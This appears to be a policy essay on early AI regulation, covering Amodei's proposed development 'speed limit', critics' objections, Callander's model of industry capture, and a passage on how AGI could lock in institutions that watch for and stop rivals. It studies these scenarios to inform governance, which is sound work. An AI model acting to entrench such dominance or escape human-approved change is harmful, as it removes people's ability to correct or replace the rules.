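An existing institution helps most when there are several years to use it. Over 20 years, a government that waited would probably get good rules anyway. Over one year, reform will probably fail whether or not the government waited, and a flawed early law will still have its flaws when they matter most. In the two-period example, a government could accept a law that did up to 20 units of harm in each period, because reform might follow. With no later period, that limit falls to 0, so the first law has to be worth having without reform.

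People who expect transformative AI very soon should therefore be pickier about the first rules than people who expect it in ten years, even though they have more reason to hurry. They should also prefer capacity that works immediately, such as testers with access to models, over procedures that need several rounds of revision to be useful.

Congress does have one comparatively fast route for AI rules, which is to add them to the defence bill it passes every year. In late November, lawmakers were negotiating to put three bills on exports of AI chips and related technology into a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Legislators can reopen rules passed this way a year later, though lobbyists can also use that opportunity to seek changes.

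### Slowing AI down, or hurrying governments

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and thresholds that tie further progress to safety. He rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

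The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build their next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An agency such as CAISI, the American testing center, would also set the capability thresholds, for which Amodei proposes no values. He would have Congress enact a rough number and leave the corrections to an agency, as with the adjustable law in the opening example. CAISI has no permanent director and little money.

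It is unclear how much time the 90-day wait would add. If a developer takes six months to build each model and stops all work for 90 days before starting the next, each model would take nine months, and progress would slow from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.3 times. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the older model. The shortest objection period for changing Europe's computing threshold is also about 90 days, so a regulator would need a draft ready when the wait began.

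Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these measures experiments, and he wants legal duties because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. Amodei's proposal would cover only frontier companies, so it wouldn't impose those costs on small firms at first. But a regulator might later need to lower the threshold, because small models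 that anyone can download pose their own dangers. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for either, though Anthropic's draft bill a month earlier would have overridden some state laws.

Other critics find the outline too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy. If companies treat required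 documents as a formality, regulators will learn little from them about how to improve the law, even if they have many years to do it.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, and Intelsat's founders, mostly allies, took two years to get from an American statute to a signed agreement. A year might be enough for a short text that creates a body and a procedure for adding rules, but it is probably too short to settle limits that both the United States and China would accept. The deadline therefore suits the strategy of building early, provided that negotiators don't save time by letting every member veto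 later changes, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention can.

### An industry that grows into an interest group

Even with enough time, legislators may lack the power to act. The Stanford political economist Steven Callander describes the problem as a race in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Regulating AI* (2025). He sets out his model in words rather than equations:

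1. People mostly learn what a new technology does by using it, so governments learn more as the industry grows.
2. Growth brings political weight. How much depends on the number of votes in the industry and its suppliers, public sympathy, money, and where the voters live.
3. The industry uses that weight to shape rules in its favour, and regulators gradually lose control.
4. By the time regulators know which rules would be best, they may be unable to impose them.

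A numerical version, with invented figures, makes the logic clearer. Measure the industry's size from 0 to 100.

| What the government does early on | Size at which regulators know the right rule | Size at which the industry can block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50 | 40 | Too late |
| Tests models in its own laboratory | 30 | 40 | In time |
| Gives an independent agency power to make rules | 50 | 70 | In time |

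The table doesn't include the speed of growth. If learning and political power both depend only on the industry's size, slowing the industry delays both equally and doesn't change the result. A wait such as Amodei's helps in this race only if people learn something during it that they wouldn't have learned from watching the industry grow.

Governments may also learn more slowly than Callander assumes. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that they have lost sight of where AI is going because its foundations, unlike the internet's, were built by private companies. Even outsiders whom a company invites in cannot always share what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative because, the company said, it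 could help other developers speed up. Kim would model AI regulation on that of genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, without trying to match the companies' research.

The industry's political power also affects which technologies companies develop. The first companies in a market are usually the first to gain political influence, and Callander expects them to lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Later companies then copy that approach so that the leaders can't use regulation against them, and better alternatives go untried. This gives Sacks's complaint some theoretical support. A first AI law with detailed testing standards could protect the methods of the companies that helped write it, and would be harder to correct once every competitor had adopted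 those methods.

The first of Callander's two remedies is to stop market power from turning into political power, for example by giving AI regulation to an independent agency early. The Senate's 60-vote rule would then make it hard for an industry to get Congress to remove the agency's powers. He asks readers to imagine finance if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. But this protection has limits. In February 2025 the Trump administration, without any vote in Congress, ordered the bureau's staff to stop work.

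The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no group of companies has every source of influence. Legislators might separate the businesses with the most money from those with many employees and a sympathetic public. If companies competed politically, they might also reveal through lobbying what they privately know about AI. But breaking up an industry takes political power too, so a government would have to do it early, before it knew much about the harms.

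By late 2026 the AI industry's influence was growing in some respects and shrinking in others. It had more money than ever, since Anthropic had just made the largest initial public offering in history. But lawmakers and White House officials had come to see its leaders as a "monumental political liability," Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Companies were also divided over Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed, as did President Trump. In The Business Times's view, the midterm elections and public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

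This is some evidence against a steady loss of control, though little of it concerns laws. VandeHei and Allen point out that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

If the industry's power keeps growing, it hurts people who wait more than people who build. In the example with one attempt a year, if the chance of success falls by a quarter every year on both paths, the chance of having good rules after ten years is 55% with an institution and 32% without, instead of 89% and 65%. The government that waited can no longer catch up with more time, because its later attempts are almost certain to fail. The flawed institution does better only because its yearly chance started higher, and a law that needs new votes for every improvement might not have that advantage. California's SB 53 faces this risk because only the Legislature can change its definitions, whereas New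 York's new office can write rules without going back to legislators.

### Institutions that nobody could change

Advanced AI might also make institutions far more durable than any in the past. Past institutions have changed because rulers died, officials had their own aims, and foreign powers and new technologies disrupted them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove most of these sources of change.

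They argue that AI systems could store an institution's aims in great detail, apply them to new situations, and keep error-corrected copies in many places. The systems could also replace the institution's human staff. To keep its aims from drifting, the founders could test the systems in simulations and reset them regularly, or consult a fresh copy of the original system about hard decisions. If the institution had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could also watch for rivals and stop them. Such an institution could probably pursue its aims for millions of years.

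Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is feasible but do not claim it is likely. It requires a reliable way to give AI systems the intended aims, which nobody has yet. The longest-lasting version would also require most of the world's major powers to support the institution. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises later work that adds other routes to permanent effects, such as a global concentration of power and the settlement of space, with little confidence that they will happen.

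A milder version of this problem could affect an ordinary AI regulator. Officials have often repaired weak laws by interpreting them generously, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did. An agency that handed most of its decisions to AI systems designed to follow its original instructions would be harder for industry to capture, but it would also be less likely to find a better reading of a bad rule.

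Durability could also help reformers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine preserving several aims, including that people make future decisions democratically. They also note that an institution could resist every kind of change except the decisions of certain people. Such an institution would be hard to remove, but its rules would stay easy to change, as people who build early hope. But the choice of who can change the rules would then matter more than any threshold in them, and a mistake in that choice might be permanent.

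Some scholars doubt that society would enter such an arrangement without resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises related scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI and hardly resist. He expects conflict to produce reversals, sudden shifts and different results in different countries, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they think is coming. He cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, though he admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also imagines an opposing bloc of employees and suppliers whose livelihoods depend on AI. This resembles Callander's account of how an industry gains votes.

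If Jedlička is right, reformers will get further openings, and so will people who want to abolish or weaken the rules. Resistance would do little once an institution had the dominance that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, so any useful openings would have to come earlier. Legislators could prepare by requiring that people, not AI systems, approve any change to an AI institution's powers. This requirement would probably be easy to add to a first law today, while hardly anyone's income or authority depends on leaving it out.
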